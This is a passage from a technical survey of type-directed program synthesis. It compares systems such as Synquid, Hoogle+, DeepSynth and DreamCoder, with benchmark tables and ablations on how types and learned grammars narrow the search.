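Lee and Cho compared Trio with Smyth and with Burst (2022), neither of which requires trace completeness. They used 60 tasks, 45 of them from Myth's suite, and checked by hand whether each program was the intended one.

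| System | Tasks solved | Intended program | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trio | 59 | 51 | 1.9 |
| Burst | 50 | 46 | 2.1 |
| Smyth | 50 | 45 | 4.4 |

Trio found more of the intended programs, but it also returned eight wrong ones, compared with four for Burst and five for Smyth. A better search can also find wrong programs that fit the examples. When Lee and Cho had Trio collect all the solutions it could find with its current building blocks and choose the simplest, this corrected five of the eight errors without further examples.

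Another error occurred because a restriction excluded the intended program. To make sure that programs finish, Trio allows a recursive call only if its input is smaller than the original by a fixed ordering. A common way of reversing a list moves elements one at a time to a second list, so the input ([1, 2], []) leads to a call on ([2], [1]), which Trio does not count as smaller. Trio instead returned a different program that fitted the examples.

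In a second experiment, a checker compared each proposed program with a correct implementation and returned an input on which the two differed. Trio solved 57 tasks this way, taking about five rounds on average. Burst solved 54, and Smyth solved 39, down from 50 when people wrote the examples. Smyth's performance therefore depended more on who chose the examples than Trio's did.

### What types remove and what examples remove

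All these systems use both types and examples, so their overall results do not show how much each contributes. The researchers tested this by switching off parts of their systems. The table gives the number of tasks solved. Trio's figures cover only the 15 tasks that Lee and Cho added to the older suite.

| System | Tasks | Full system | Without reasoning from examples during search | Without types |
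|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ² | 41 | 41 | 37 | 14 |
| Scrybe | 57 | 50 | 40 | not measured |
| Trio | 15 | 14 | 8 | not measured |

The reduced version of Trio lacks both the blocks and a method that derives new examples from sample outputs of library functions. The blocks mattered more, since Trio solved 13 tasks with only the blocks and 9 with only the sample outputs.

Only Feser and colleagues also switched off types, which had a much larger effect than switching off the derived examples. λ² took 0.11 seconds to find a program that repeats each element of a list, 0.86 seconds without derived examples and 378 seconds without types. On average, the full system was about six times as fast as the version without derived examples. There is no comparable average for types because the untyped version could not solve 27 of the 41 tasks within ten minutes and eight gigabytes of memory.

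This is good evidence that types speed up the search, but not that they reduce the number of examples needed. Because λ² infers the type from the examples, the type contains no extra information about what the user wants. As in the typed version of Metagol, types help λ² find the same programs sooner. The gain is far larger than Metagol's, perhaps because λ² builds nested programs with several holes and can use a type to reject a part before it has a complete program to run.

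Deriving examples let Scrybe solve ten more tasks and made it about five times as fast on average on the tasks it could solve either way. But the derivation also takes time. Mulleners and colleagues found that searching a tree of lists for a number took 0.96 seconds with derived examples and 0.31 without. They suggest that a synthesizer should decide case by case whether the derivation is worth the time. The order in which a search tries candidates also matters, and later systems learn it from data.

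### Choosing types for polymorphic operations

A typed search has to choose a type for each type variable in the operations it uses. Suppose it needs a list of truth values and tries map, whose type is (a → b) → list of a → list of b. The variable b must be the type of truth values, but a could be any of infinitely many types, such as integers, lists of integers, or lists of lists of integers.

Osera (2019) writes in *Constraint-Based Type-Directed Program Synthesis* that earlier systems tried all the types they could form from what was available. This can waste a lot of work, because the search may choose integers for the type variable *a* when the library has no function from integers to truth values, or consider the empty list again for every possible element type.

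Osera's remedy is to leave a undecided and let later choices determine it, using the same unification method that Milner's type checker uses. Suppose the available values are map, a list of integers l and a function isEven from integers to truth values. The search proceeds in three steps:

1. It chooses map for the goal, a list of truth values. This sets b to truth value and leaves a unknown.
2. It needs a function from a to truth value and chooses isEven. This sets a to integer.
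3. It needs a list of integers and chooses l, which completes map(isEven, l).

If two choices require the type variable a to be different types, the search abandons that program at once. The order of the choices affects how often this happens. If the search chose the list first, it might pick a list of words and find only later that no function turns words into truth values. Osera therefore recommends choosing functions before their arguments. The method doesn't cover every case, because the search must still settle a value's full type before splitting on it. Osera considers this tolerable because synthesizers already restrict which values they split on.

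Osera built the method into Scythe, a tool that fills holes in Haskell programs. He reports only a preliminary trial on small functions, without timings, so it does not show how much the method saves. But Scythe needed very few examples. It does not reject a program because an example for a recursive call is missing, and it found stutter from the single example [a1, a2] → [a1, a1, a2, a2], where a1 and a2 stand for any two values. The user also told it which argument shrinks in the recursive call.

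Scythe can produce useful results without examples if the type is restrictive enough. One task was to write a function that takes a default and an optional value, and returns the optional value if there is one and the default otherwise. Within its limits on program size, Scythe found only three programs of this type. One was correct, and the other two always returned the default. A user could pick the right one by reading them.

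Taxi, the 2026 tool for polymorphic functions, also treats the elements in an example as stand-ins for any value. The polymorphic signatures that users give to Scythe and Taxi contain information that the examples do not, unlike the type that λ² infers from its examples.

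## Types that carry more of the specification

A refinement type carries more information than an ordinary type because it adds a condition that the data must satisfy. For example, {v: integer | v ≥ 0} is the type of integers v that are at least 0.

In the small list language, tail could have the refinement type

x: {list | len(x) ≥ 1} → {v: list | len(v) = len(x) − 1}

where v stands for the result. A checker can now reject tail(tail(x)), which fails on [7], unless it knows that x has at least two elements. If the type of map records that map preserves length, the checker can also reject the rule in Morel's thesis whose list lengths don't match.

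Conditions can also replace examples. The earlier count of 27 behaviours on three-element lists was for polymorphic functions that preserve the length of their input. A refinement type can express this restriction, and further conditions leave fewer behaviours.

| Requirement added to list of a → list of a | Behaviours left on lists of three elements |
|---|---|
| None | Infinitely many |
| Same length | 27 |
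| Same length and same elements | 6 |
| Same length, and every pair of elements in the opposite order | 1 |

The last requirement describes reversing a list. A single example can also reduce the 27 behaviours to one, but only for lists of three elements. The refinement type covers lists of every length, so it excludes the program that swaps the first and last elements.

### Examples written as types

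Frankle, Osera and colleagues, in *Example-Directed Synthesis* (2016), treat each input-output example as a refinement type. They read the number 2 as a type whose only value is 2, so [2, 1] → 2 is the type of functions that return 2 when given [2, 1]. A function that fits several examples has all of their types at once, so a user can write the examples as a single type:

([] → 0) and ([1] → 1) and ([2, 1] → 2)

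Synthesis from examples then becomes a type inhabitation problem.

A user who wants the length of a list may get a smaller program from the synthesizer that returns 0 for the empty list and the first element of any other list. The user can exclude this program by adding the negative example [0] → not 0. This contains less information than [0] → 1, which excludes every output except 1, but it is useful when the user can see that an output is wrong and doesn't want to work out the right one.

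Frankle and colleagues rewrite each "not" in terms of other types before the search starts. This works for a specific input, but not for a statement such as "returns true for every number". Its negation is "returns false for some number", which their types can't express because there are infinitely many numbers.

Disjunction lets the user join alternatives with "or". For a function that subtracts one but stops at zero, (0 or 1) → 0 replaces the examples 0 → 0 and 1 → 0. The specification is shorter but contains the same information. The user can shorten it further by putting a whole type in place of an input. The clause [number, number] → 2 covers every list of two numbers, so it replaces infinitely many examples. Specifying length with clauses like this rules out the program that returns the first element, so no negative example is needed.

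Frankle and colleagues measured the size of the specification rather than whether users needed fewer examples, because one clause can cover many inputs. They counted the nodes of the specification's syntax tree, which are roughly its individual symbols. They rewrote the specifications of 31 of their 51 benchmark programs, choosing those that looked easy to shorten.

| Program | Examples only | With "or", "not" and whole types | With polymorphic types |
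|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a list | 45 | 28 | 28 |
| Repeat each element (stutter) | 55 | 46 | 43 |
| map | 112 | 90 | 38 |
| filter | 189 | 153 | 66 |
| Add an element at the end | 181 | 181 | 46 |

The first set of features most often reduced the number of examples needed by 10% to 20%, while polymorphism sometimes reduced it by nearly 75%. Several benchmarks treat a list of pairs as a dictionary. When the keys and values were numbers, the synthesizer tried adding or subtracting one instead of looking anything up, so the researchers had to choose the numbers in their examples carefully. Arithmetic on polymorphic keys and values is ill-typed, so the type excludes wrong programs that could have fitted the examples, and the synthesizer needs fewer examples.

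The richer types did not make the search faster. When the synthesizer had to choose an argument for a function, it could use the refinements to narrow the options or try every expression of the right ordinary type. Trying every expression was the fastest method overall. For a program that takes the first n elements of a list, it took 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 27 seconds for the methods that used refinements. Frankle and colleagues explain that the synthesizer stores the results of earlier searches and can reuse them more often with ordinary types, because it often needs the same ordinary type again but seldom exactly the same refinement.

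### Inserting into a sorted list

A synthesizer can also work from general conditions alone, without input-output examples. *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2015) introduced Synquid, which takes a refinement type and returns a program that it has proved to satisfy that type on every input.

Suppose the user wants insert(x, l), which puts x in its proper place in a sorted list l. The ordinary signature a → list of a → list of a is too weak, because a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, as Polikarpova shows in the talk *generating programs from types*. The user has to add that the output is sorted and contains x and the elements of l.

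The first condition goes into the definition of a sorted list. Such a list is either empty or has the form h : t, where t is a sorted list whose elements are all at least h. The second goes into the signature:

x: a → l: sorted list of a → {v: sorted list of a | elems(v) = elems(l) ∪ {x}}

Here elems gives the set of elements in a list. The search then runs roughly as follows:

1. Synquid considers the case where l is empty and tries returning []. The output must contain x, but [] contains nothing. Synquid rejects this choice without looking at the other case, and later accepts the one-element list [x].
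2. For l = h : t, it tries x : l. This list has the right elements, but it is sorted only if x ≤ h. Synquid finds the weakest condition that makes a candidate correct and uses it as the test in an "if".
3. When x > h, it tries h : □. By the definition of a sorted list, the hole needs a sorted list whose elements are all at least h.
4. It tries a recursive call in the hole. Because insert is polymorphic, Synquid can set its element type to "values that are at least h", so both arguments must meet that requirement. In this branch x does, and so does t, because l was sorted. The call insert(x, t) completes the program.

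Synquid has to divide the condition on a whole expression into conditions on its parts. This is easy for an "if", since each branch must satisfy the original condition whenever it runs. A function application is harder. If f(e) must be at least 0, f could subtract one from a positive e or add one to an e greater than −1, among infinitely many other possibilities. Synquid therefore passes down to the parts only requirements that every solution must meet.

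Suppose the goal is a list of exactly five positive numbers and the unfinished program is append(k, □). Synquid rejects this program without filling the hole if the type of k allows it to contain 0, because appending a second list can't remove the 0. It also rejects the program if k has six elements, because the result would be too long.

Polikarpova and colleagues tested Synquid on 64 tasks, including five sorting algorithms and operations on balanced search trees. It solved all of them, 57 within five seconds. The researchers had set the limits on program size separately for each task; when similar tasks shared limits, three tasks exceeded two minutes.

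When the researchers switched off the early checks on partly built function applications, 33 of the 64 tasks ran out of time or memory. The effect varied widely between tasks. Synthesis time rose only from 0.25 to 0.68 seconds for insertion into a sorted list, but from under two seconds to over two minutes for insertion into a binary search tree (smaller keys on the left of each node, larger ones on the right). The checks only reduce the time and memory the search uses, because the full type check would reject the same programs later.

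The proof guarantees that the program satisfies the type, but the type may not capture everything the user wants. Since elems gives a set, it ignores repetition, so the type allows inserting 2 into [2] to return either [2] or [2, 2]. The program above returns [2, 2].

Synquid can sometimes infer a type for a helper function. When Polikarpova and colleagues used it to synthesize a list-sorting function with a right-to-left fold as the only library function, it inferred that the combining function must insert an element into a sorted list. It then synthesized that function, producing insertion sort. λ² uses hand-written rules to derive examples for such arguments, while Synquid derives a condition from the type of the fold. However, the researchers could not express a suitable type for a left-to-right fold.

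### Searching a large library

In these experiments, Synquid received only a few library functions per task, but a working programmer may have hundreds to choose from. *Program Synthesis by Type-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Guo, James and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with H+, also known as Hoogle+, which takes only an ordinary Haskell type and returns a ranked list of programs built from library functions. Polikarpova contrasts H+'s ordinary types, which are easier for programmers to write, with Synquid's refinement types, which are less ambiguous.

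Suppose a user has a default value d and a list l of optional values, and wants the first value that is present, or d if there is none. The program's type is a → list of optional a → a, and three library functions are enough to write it.

| Function | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fromMaybe | a → optional a → a | The optional value, or the default if it is missing |
| catMaybes | list of optional a → list of a | All the values that are present |
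| listToMaybe | list of a → optional a | The first element, if there is one |

One can picture the library as a map on which types are places and functions are roads. A program is then a route from the input types to the output type. With polymorphic functions the map is infinite, since a type variable can stand for any type. H+ starts with a coarse map that merges many types into one place, and separates them when a route turns out to be ill-typed. With the coarsest possible map, the search goes like this:

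1. All types share one place. The shortest route uses only fromMaybe and gives fromMaybe(d, l). The type check fails because l is a list and fromMaybe needs an optional value. H+ looks for the most general form of the error, which is that no list of any kind would work here, and gives "list of anything" its own place. Swapping the two arguments also fails, so H+ separates the type a as well.
2. The next route gives fromMaybe(d, listToMaybe(l)). The elements of l are already optional, so listToMaybe returns an optional optional value. H+ adds places for "optional optional anything" and "list of optional anything".
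3. The next route gives fromMaybe(d, listToMaybe(catMaybes(l))), which is well-typed.

H+ generalizes each error to rule out many other programs with the same mistake. Guo and colleagues tested several versions on 44 queries, with a library of 291 functions and a 60-second limit.

| Version | Queries with a well-typed program |
|---|---|
| Separate places for all types up to one level of nesting | 0 |
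| Coarse map based on the types in the query, never refined | 37 |
| The same map, refined without limit | 34 |
| The same map, refined up to ten places | 43 |

The last version took a median of 1.4 seconds to find its first program. Unlimited refinement did worse than no refinement because it eventually separated types whose differences didn't matter to the query, and the map became too large to search.

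Well-typed programs are often not what the user wants. The researchers judged the first five results for each query themselves and found at least one useful program for 32 of the 44 queries. Of all the programs they judged, 37% were useful. H+ normally requires a program to use all of its inputs, and without this rule the share fell to 13%. With the full library, the intended program for the optional values came 18th. An example with default 0, the list [missing, 5, 7] and output 5 would exclude any program that returns the default or the last value.

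A more polymorphic query can also improve the ranking. For a function that looks up a key in a list of pairs, H+ returns the intended program first if the keys can be of any type with an equality test. When Guo and colleagues restricted the keys to integers, H+ returned many irrelevant programs, including one that used the key as a position in the list.

In *Liquid Tree Automata* (2026), Mishra and Jagannathan combine refinement types with large libraries. Their tool, Hegel, stores candidate programs in a tree automaton, a compact structure in which many programs share the same parts. For each function application, the condition known for the argument must imply the condition the function needs. Hegel removes parts that no well-typed program can use and merges parts whose types are logically equivalent.

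In one query, the inputs are two numbers x and y and a list z, and the output is a pair of lists, the first with at most x elements and the second with at most len(z) − y. The program splitAt(y, drop(x, z)) has the right ordinary type, but its first list can have up to y elements, which may be more than x. A correct program splits z after y elements and keeps the first x elements of the first part. With a library of about 300 functions, Hegel found this program in 15 seconds, while Synquid and Hoogle+ found no solution in three minutes.

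Even this type leaves much undecided. If y is no larger than the length of z, a pair of empty lists also satisfies the type. Hegel can merge parts by type because the type is its only specification. Two expressions may both have the type "list of two elements" and still return different lists, so a synthesizer that also used examples could not treat them as interchangeable.

Synquid and Hegel both state their conditions in a separate logic, but in a language with dependent types, an ordinary type can contain values. The type Vec n A, for example, contains the lists of length n whose elements have type A, and the type of map can state that map turns a Vec n A into a Vec n B. Checking a candidate against its specification is then type checking. *Program synthesis with dependent types* (Janjić, 2024) presents a prototype synthesizer built on this idea. While a program still has holes, the type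 checker keeps a list of constraints that it can't yet solve. If a choice makes one of these constraints impossible to satisfy, for example by requiring a list of length 2 to have length 1, the search abandons every program that includes that choice.

### Writing the type or writing the examples

One objection to such types is that they move work from the synthesizer to the user. In the small list language, the type {v: integer | v = total(x)}, where total is the logic's name for the sum of a list, identifies sum(x) without examples. But a user who can write this type has already written the program in another notation. Green's logical specifications of 1969 had the same weakness.

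Polikarpova and colleagues reply that a refinement type is often shorter than the examples it replaces. They compared the size of Synquid's specifications with the number of examples that Myth and λ² needed for the same tasks.

| Task | Compared with | Examples | Size of Synquid's conditions (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert into a sorted list | Myth | 12 | 8 |
| Insert into a binary search tree | Myth | 20 | 8 |
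| Remove adjacent duplicates | Myth | 13 | 5 |
| Remove all duplicates | λ² | 7 | 13 |
| Drop the first n elements | λ² | 6 | 11 |

One of the last two columns counts examples and the other counts nodes. Because one example contains several nodes, the comparison favours Synquid more than the raw numbers show. Frankle and colleagues needed 59 nodes to specify dropping the first n elements, even with polymorphic types. However, Synquid's figures leave out the definitions of data types such as sorted lists, which a user must write once but can reuse.

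Insertion into a search tree is the clearest case for types. Each of Myth's 20 examples contains two whole trees, and the user has to work out where the new key belongs. The refinement type requires only that the result be a search tree containing the old keys and the new one.

For other tasks, the type is no easier to write than the program. The conditions for rotating a balanced tree to the left take 104 nodes, and the code that Synquid produces takes 91. To specify list reversal, the user has to write that any relation that holds between earlier and later elements of the input must hold between later and earlier elements of the output. Most people would find it easier to write the example [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1]. For merge sort, the user also has to supply types for the helper functions that split and merge lists, which requires knowing how the algorithm works.

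Synquid's types cannot express some functions. Of the ten hardest λ² tasks, Polikarpova and colleagues could express only three. The other seven included collecting the nodes of a tree that satisfy a given condition and inserting a tree under every leaf of another. Synquid limits the conditions in its types to a logic in which a solver can always decide whether one condition implies another, and a more expressive logic would lose that guarantee.

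A user could also combine a partial type with a few examples. The type for sorted insertion guarantees that the output is sorted and has the correct set of elements, and the example insert(2, [2]) = [2, 2] would exclude a program that drops the repeated element. Polikarpova and colleagues suggest combining Synquid's conditions with the example types of Frankle and colleagues as future work.

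## Typed grammars combined with learned search

Refinement types rule out more programs than ordinary types do, but the user has to write them. A learner can also learn from tasks it has already solved. If most people who ask for a list → integer program want a sum, the learner can try sum before length, although the signature allows both. Several synthesizers combine types with what was learned from earlier tasks by turning a typed language into a grammar and learning probabilities for its rules. The types determine which programs have a non-zero probability, and the learned probabilities determine the order in which the search tries them.

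### From a signature to a grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols until none are left. If a synthesizer ignores types, a single symbol E can stand for any program in the small list language:

E → x | 0 | succ(E) | length(E) | sum(E) | tail(E) | reverse(E)

The bars separate the seven rules. Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, describe a synthesizer, now known as DeepSynth, that compiles a typed language into a grammar with separate symbols for separate types. For the signature list → integer, the small language becomes

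Int → 0 | succ(Int) | length(List) | sum(List)

List → x | tail(List) | reverse(List)

The search starts from Int because the user wants an integer, and x belongs to List because the input is a list. Each symbol works like a typed hole, so the grammar produces only well-typed programs, which need no later type check.

A different signature gives a different grammar. For integer → integer, x moves to Int, and List keeps only tail(List) and reverse(List), which never lead to a finished program. The compiler deletes rules like these, along with any symbol the search can't reach, which leaves Int → x | 0 | succ(Int). The search then never chooses an operation whose argument can't be built.

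Symbols can also carry more information than a type. Fijalkow and colleagues mention the last few operations used, or facts such as whether a list is sorted. In the small language, a second list symbol could prevent a program from reversing a list twice in a row:

List → x | tail(List) | reverse(List′)

List′ → x | tail(List)

This leaves 23 of the 31 integer-returning programs with four operations. The language as a whole loses no behaviour, because each deleted program has a shorter equivalent.

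### Probabilities on the rules

In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol add to 1. The prior of a program is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. If every rule for a symbol is equally likely, sum(x) has prior 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/49 without types. With types, sum is one of four possible rules and x is one of three, so the prior rises to 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Encoding the program then takes about 3.6 bits instead of 5.6.

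| Program | Prior without types | Prior with list → integer |
|---|---|---|
| sum(x) | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| length(x) | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| sum(tail(x)) | 0.29% | 2.8% |
| succ(succ(0)) | 0.29% | 1.6% |
| tail(length(x)) | 0.29% | 0 |

The untyped grammar wastes about 57% of its probability on ill-typed programs. Let l be the probability that it produces a well-typed program that returns a list. Such a program is either x or one of tail and reverse applied to a shorter program of the same kind, so l = 1/7 + (2/7)l, which gives l = 1/5. The same reasoning for programs that return an integer gives i = 1/7 + (1/7)i + (2/7)l, so i = 7/30. Ill-typed programs get the remaining 1 − 1/5 − 7/30 = 17/30.

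A typed grammar with equal probabilities removes the other 77% and also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining programs. It gives succ(length(tail(x))) a prior of 0.69%, whereas simply scaling up the remaining probabilities would give 0.18%. The prior is higher because each choice is among fewer rules, so longer programs lose less probability at each step. The order of programs can also change. Without types, sum(tail(x)) and succ(succ(0)) are tied, but the typed grammar puts sum(tail(x)) first. Morel's proof that typed and untyped learners find the same program assumes that both use the same order, so it does not automatically apply here. A designer who wants to keep the old order has to adjust the rule probabilities.

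The signature cannot separate sum(x) from length(x), but learned probabilities can. Suppose a neural network is given the example [5, 1, 4] → 10 and assigns sum a probability of 70% and each of the other three Int rules 10%. The prior of sum(x) rises to 23%, and that of length(x) falls to 3.3%. As long as no rule's probability is zero, the search can still reach every program in the grammar, but a bad prediction slows the search and can put a wrong program that fits the examples ahead of the right one.

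Learning the order in which to try programs can reduce the number of examples needed as well as the amount of search. For a learner that returns the first program that fits, the finite-class bound depends on how many candidates come before the target. Fewer candidates come before it if the learner fixes the order before the task begins and the task resembles earlier ones. The bound does not directly cover a network that chooses the order after reading the examples, because the derivation assumes that the order does not depend on them.

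### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that learns both the probabilities and new operations. Its programs are lambda calculus terms with polymorphic types. Its predecessor, EC2, presented in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (Ellis, Morales and colleagues, 2018), used the type system that developed from Milner's work. EC2 gives one weight to each operation in the library and one to variables, and these weights act like rule probabilities. At each hole, only operations whose types fit are considered. For a new task, a neural network uses the examples to replace the general weights with task-specific ones.

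DreamCoder works through a set of training tasks in repeated cycles of three phases:

1. While "awake", it tries well-typed programs in decreasing order of probability and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. In the first "sleep" phase, it rewrites the solutions to expose parts they have in common and adds the most useful parts to the library.
3. In the second, it trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on tasks it makes up by running random programs from the library. A typical training set of 100 to 200 tasks would be too small for the network on its own.

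The discovery of map shows why the rewriting matters. DreamCoder first solved two tasks, doubling every element of a list and subtracting one from every element, with recursive programs that had little visible code in common. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite each program within the limit the researchers set, and a compact data structure lets DreamCoder search them in minutes. Some of these versions contain the same general loop, map, with a different function inside it.

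Ellis and colleagues estimate search difficulty as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely choices at each step. New library operations make programs shorter but add a few choices at each step, and the network reduces the number of likely choices. Types also reduce breadth. In the small language, they lowered the base of the exponential from 5 to 2. But once every remaining choice has the right type, types can't reduce breadth further.

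Sorting a list shows how much the depth of a learned library can matter. DreamCoder first learned filter, then used it to build an operation for the largest element, and then one for the nth largest. With these, it took less than ten minutes to find a sorting program with five calls. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

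The network also learns type-like restrictions that are finer than types. It predicts the probability of each operation given the operation directly above it and the argument position it would fill. It can therefore learn never to add 0, although 0 and 1 have the same type. The conference version of *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2021) tested this on a language of additions. Training the network to predict one best program per task, instead of spreading probability over all equivalent ones, reduced the rate of adding zero from 31.9% to 2.5%. The network also learned to group almost all repeated additions in the same direction, which removes another kind of duplicate. DeepSynth's grammar can include some such restrictions written by hand.

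In text editing, DreamCoder trained on 128 generated tasks and then attempted 108 problems from a 2017 synthesis competition. Training raised the share it solved within ten minutes from 3.7% to 79.6% and cut its average solve time from 235 seconds to 40. The best competition entry solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under those conditions. The competition provided a separate hand-made library for each problem, but DreamCoder used a single learned library for all of them.

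Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with parts switched off. In two domains, drawing pictures and planning block towers, the full system solved nearly all the held-out tasks, while versions without library learning or without the network never solved more than 60%. Another baseline, with no learning, searched well-typed programs for 24 hours per task and tried up to 400 million of them. It did no better than DreamCoder in any domain. Types alone were not enough, but no version of DreamCoder ran without types, so the experiments do not show how much types contributed.

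These results also do not show that DreamCoder needs fewer examples, because each list-processing task had 15 examples and the researchers did not vary that number. A list program counted as a solution if it gave the right outputs for the observed inputs, so the scores mainly measure search. DreamCoder learns operations but not new data types, and Ellis and colleagues list learning new types as an open challenge.

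### Choosing type variables before the search

Like Scythe, DreamCoder infers types as it builds each program. For example, `take` returns the first `n` elements of a list and has the type `integer → list of a → list of a`, so DreamCoder has to determine the type `a` each time it uses `take`. In *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example*, Grouwstra notes that types without variables restrict a search exactly as a grammar does, but that a context-free grammar covering the polymorphic cases would quickly become unmanageable.

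DeepSynth accepts the larger grammar but limits its growth. Before the search, it replaces each type variable with every type up to a fixed size, so take becomes separate operations for lists of integers, lists of strings, and so on. With four basic types and lists of each, there are eight types, so take has 8 versions and map, which has two type variables, has 64. DeepSynth keeps the grammar manageable by removing the versions that the requested signature can't use. The size limit also excludes some programs. With these eight types, take can work on lists of lists but not on lists of lists of lists, so the grammar lacks any program that must use take on such a list in an intermediate step, even if the program's input and output are ordinary lists.

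Fijalkow and colleagues say that avoiding type inference during the search makes generating programs considerably faster. They don't measure the effect of this choice on its own. Their experiments compare ways of searching the finished grammar.

Their own method, heap search, produces each program exactly once, from most to least probable. It keeps a separate queue for each symbol. In the typed grammar with equal probabilities, the queue for Int starts with the most probable program for each rule:

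- 0, with probability 1/4
- length(x) and sum(x), each with probability 1/12
- succ(0), with probability 1/16

When the search takes sum(x) from the queue, it looks up the next program after x in the queue for List, which is tail(x), and adds sum(tail(x)) with probability 1/36. It needs to build tail(x) only once, and it can reuse the output of tail(x) when it later evaluates length(tail(x)).

If the target is a random draw from the grammar's probabilities, no method needs fewer attempts on average than trying programs in this order. Fijalkow and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar that has two equally likely rules, which in the small language would be Int → 0 and Int → succ(Int). Trying 0, succ(0), succ(succ(0)) and so on takes two attempts on average. Drawing programs at random from the same probabilities takes infinitely many, because a program with probability p takes 1/p draws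 on average and is the target with probability p. Each program therefore adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many programs. Drawing each program with probability proportional to the square root of its original probability lowers the average to 5.8, the lowest a memoryless sampler can achieve.

A test with learned probabilities used the 137 of DreamCoder's 218 list tasks that its network could handle, all of which had the signature list of integers → list of integers. The network trained on 10,000 generated problems. Each method had 100 seconds and at most a million programs per task.

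| Search method | Programs per second | Tasks solved (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Heap search | 38,735 | 97 |
| Threshold search | 25,381 | 83 |
| A* search | 6,071 | 85 |

Threshold search tries all programs above a minimum probability and then lowers the minimum. A* tries the same programs in the same order as heap search, but builds them from the top down and has to run each one from scratch. A task counted as solved when a program fitted all its examples. A* was about six times as slow as heap search and solved 12 fewer tasks. Both methods had the same types, probabilities and examples, so heap search solved more tasks only because it was faster.

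### Types as input to a neural network

DreamCoder and DeepSynth use types to restrict the search and a network to rank the remaining candidates. Grouwstra instead tested giving the network the types as input. His Typed Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis extends an existing network that fills the holes in a program one at a time. The extended network also receives the types of the inputs and outputs, the type of each hole, and the type of each expression that could fill it.

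Each of the 259 tasks paired a function in a small subset of Haskell with particular types, so the same function could appear in more than one task. Grouwstra compared the typed network with the original, an enlarged version of the original with similar capacity, and random guessing. He trained each network four times from different random starting points and counted a task as solved if any of 20 or 100 sampled programs behaved correctly.

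| Method | Solved with 20 samples | Solved with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14% | 33% |
| Original network | 13% | 37% |
| Enlarged network | 12% | 38% |
| Typed network | 22% | 48% |

The enlarged network did no better than the original, so the gain does not seem to come from size. With 100 samples, almost all of the gain came from functions of two operations, where the typed network solved 55% of tasks, compared with 36% for the original and 25% for random guessing. For functions of three operations, the typed network solved 34% and random guessing 31%. For functions of one operation, random guessing solved 84%, more than any network.

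Grouwstra reports a p-value of 0.010 for the difference between the typed and original networks, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if types made no difference. This is still weak evidence about larger problems, because the experiment used four runs per network and a small set of short programs. The thesis is also inconsistent about whether the test used 20 or 100 samples.

As with λ², the types came from the examples, so they added no information about what the user wanted. They may have helped by making existing information easier for the network to use. Part of the gain may also have come from the network learning to avoid ill-typed programs. A typed grammar excludes those without any training, but Grouwstra did not include one as a baseline. The scores therefore suggest that types are a useful input to a network, but they do not show that learned type features are better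 than enforcing the types.

### Typed languages for ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests learning from very few examples. A puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets three attempts, and only an exact answer counts. ARC therefore measures success on new inputs directly, unlike the list tasks above.

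Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, adapted DreamCoder to these puzzles with a typed language called PeARL. It has 77 operations, and its types include grids, colours, counts, positions, sizes and lists of grids. Two operations in a simplified version of the language are

topCol: grid → colour

filterCol: grid → colour → grid

The program filterCol(x, topCol(x)) keeps only the most common colour in the grid x. The type of filterCol requires the second argument to be a colour, so the search never tries a grid there.

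Their system tried 3.1 billion programs on 800 public puzzles, using an hour of processor time per puzzle. It found programs that fitted all the example pairs for 98 puzzles. Of these programs, 88 also gave the right answer on the new grid, while the other ten were well-typed but gave wrong answers. In a shorter experiment, adding the network almost doubled the number of puzzles solved. Learning new operations helped only a little, perhaps because PeARL already had powerful ones.

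| System | Easier puzzles solved (of 400) | Harder puzzles solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | 209 | 160 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 32 |
| DreamCoder with PeARL | 70 | 18 |

Icecuber, the best system in this comparison, won a 2020 competition with a fast brute-force search and no learning. Its author designed its language from hand-written solutions to 100 of the harder puzzles, which probably helps explain its high score on that set.

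Icecuber gains nothing from types. Its 142 operations all turn one grid into another, so a signature of grid → grid excludes none of the roughly 400 million sequences of four operations. Icecuber saves work by keeping only one of the sequences that produce the same grids from the puzzle's inputs. For example, it abandons a path that rotates a grid by 180 degrees twice, because that restores the original grid.

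PeARL gains more from its types, but they still narrow the search only to a limited extent, because about four in five of its functions return a grid. When a hole needs a grid, as it does at the start of every program, most of the library remains available. If types keep 80% of the options at each of four steps, they keep 41% of the combinations, compared with 2.5% for four-operation programs in the small list language. Types help more with holes that need a colour, which only colour constants and a few functions can fill.

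Splitting the grid type could exclude more programs. For example, a type that recorded a grid's dimensions could rule out a program whose output had the wrong size. Icecuber uses similar information when it predicts the size of the output grid before searching.

These scores are now of historical interest. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the newer ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, not a search through a typed grammar, so its scores do not show what types contribute.

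### Grammars and weights since 2025

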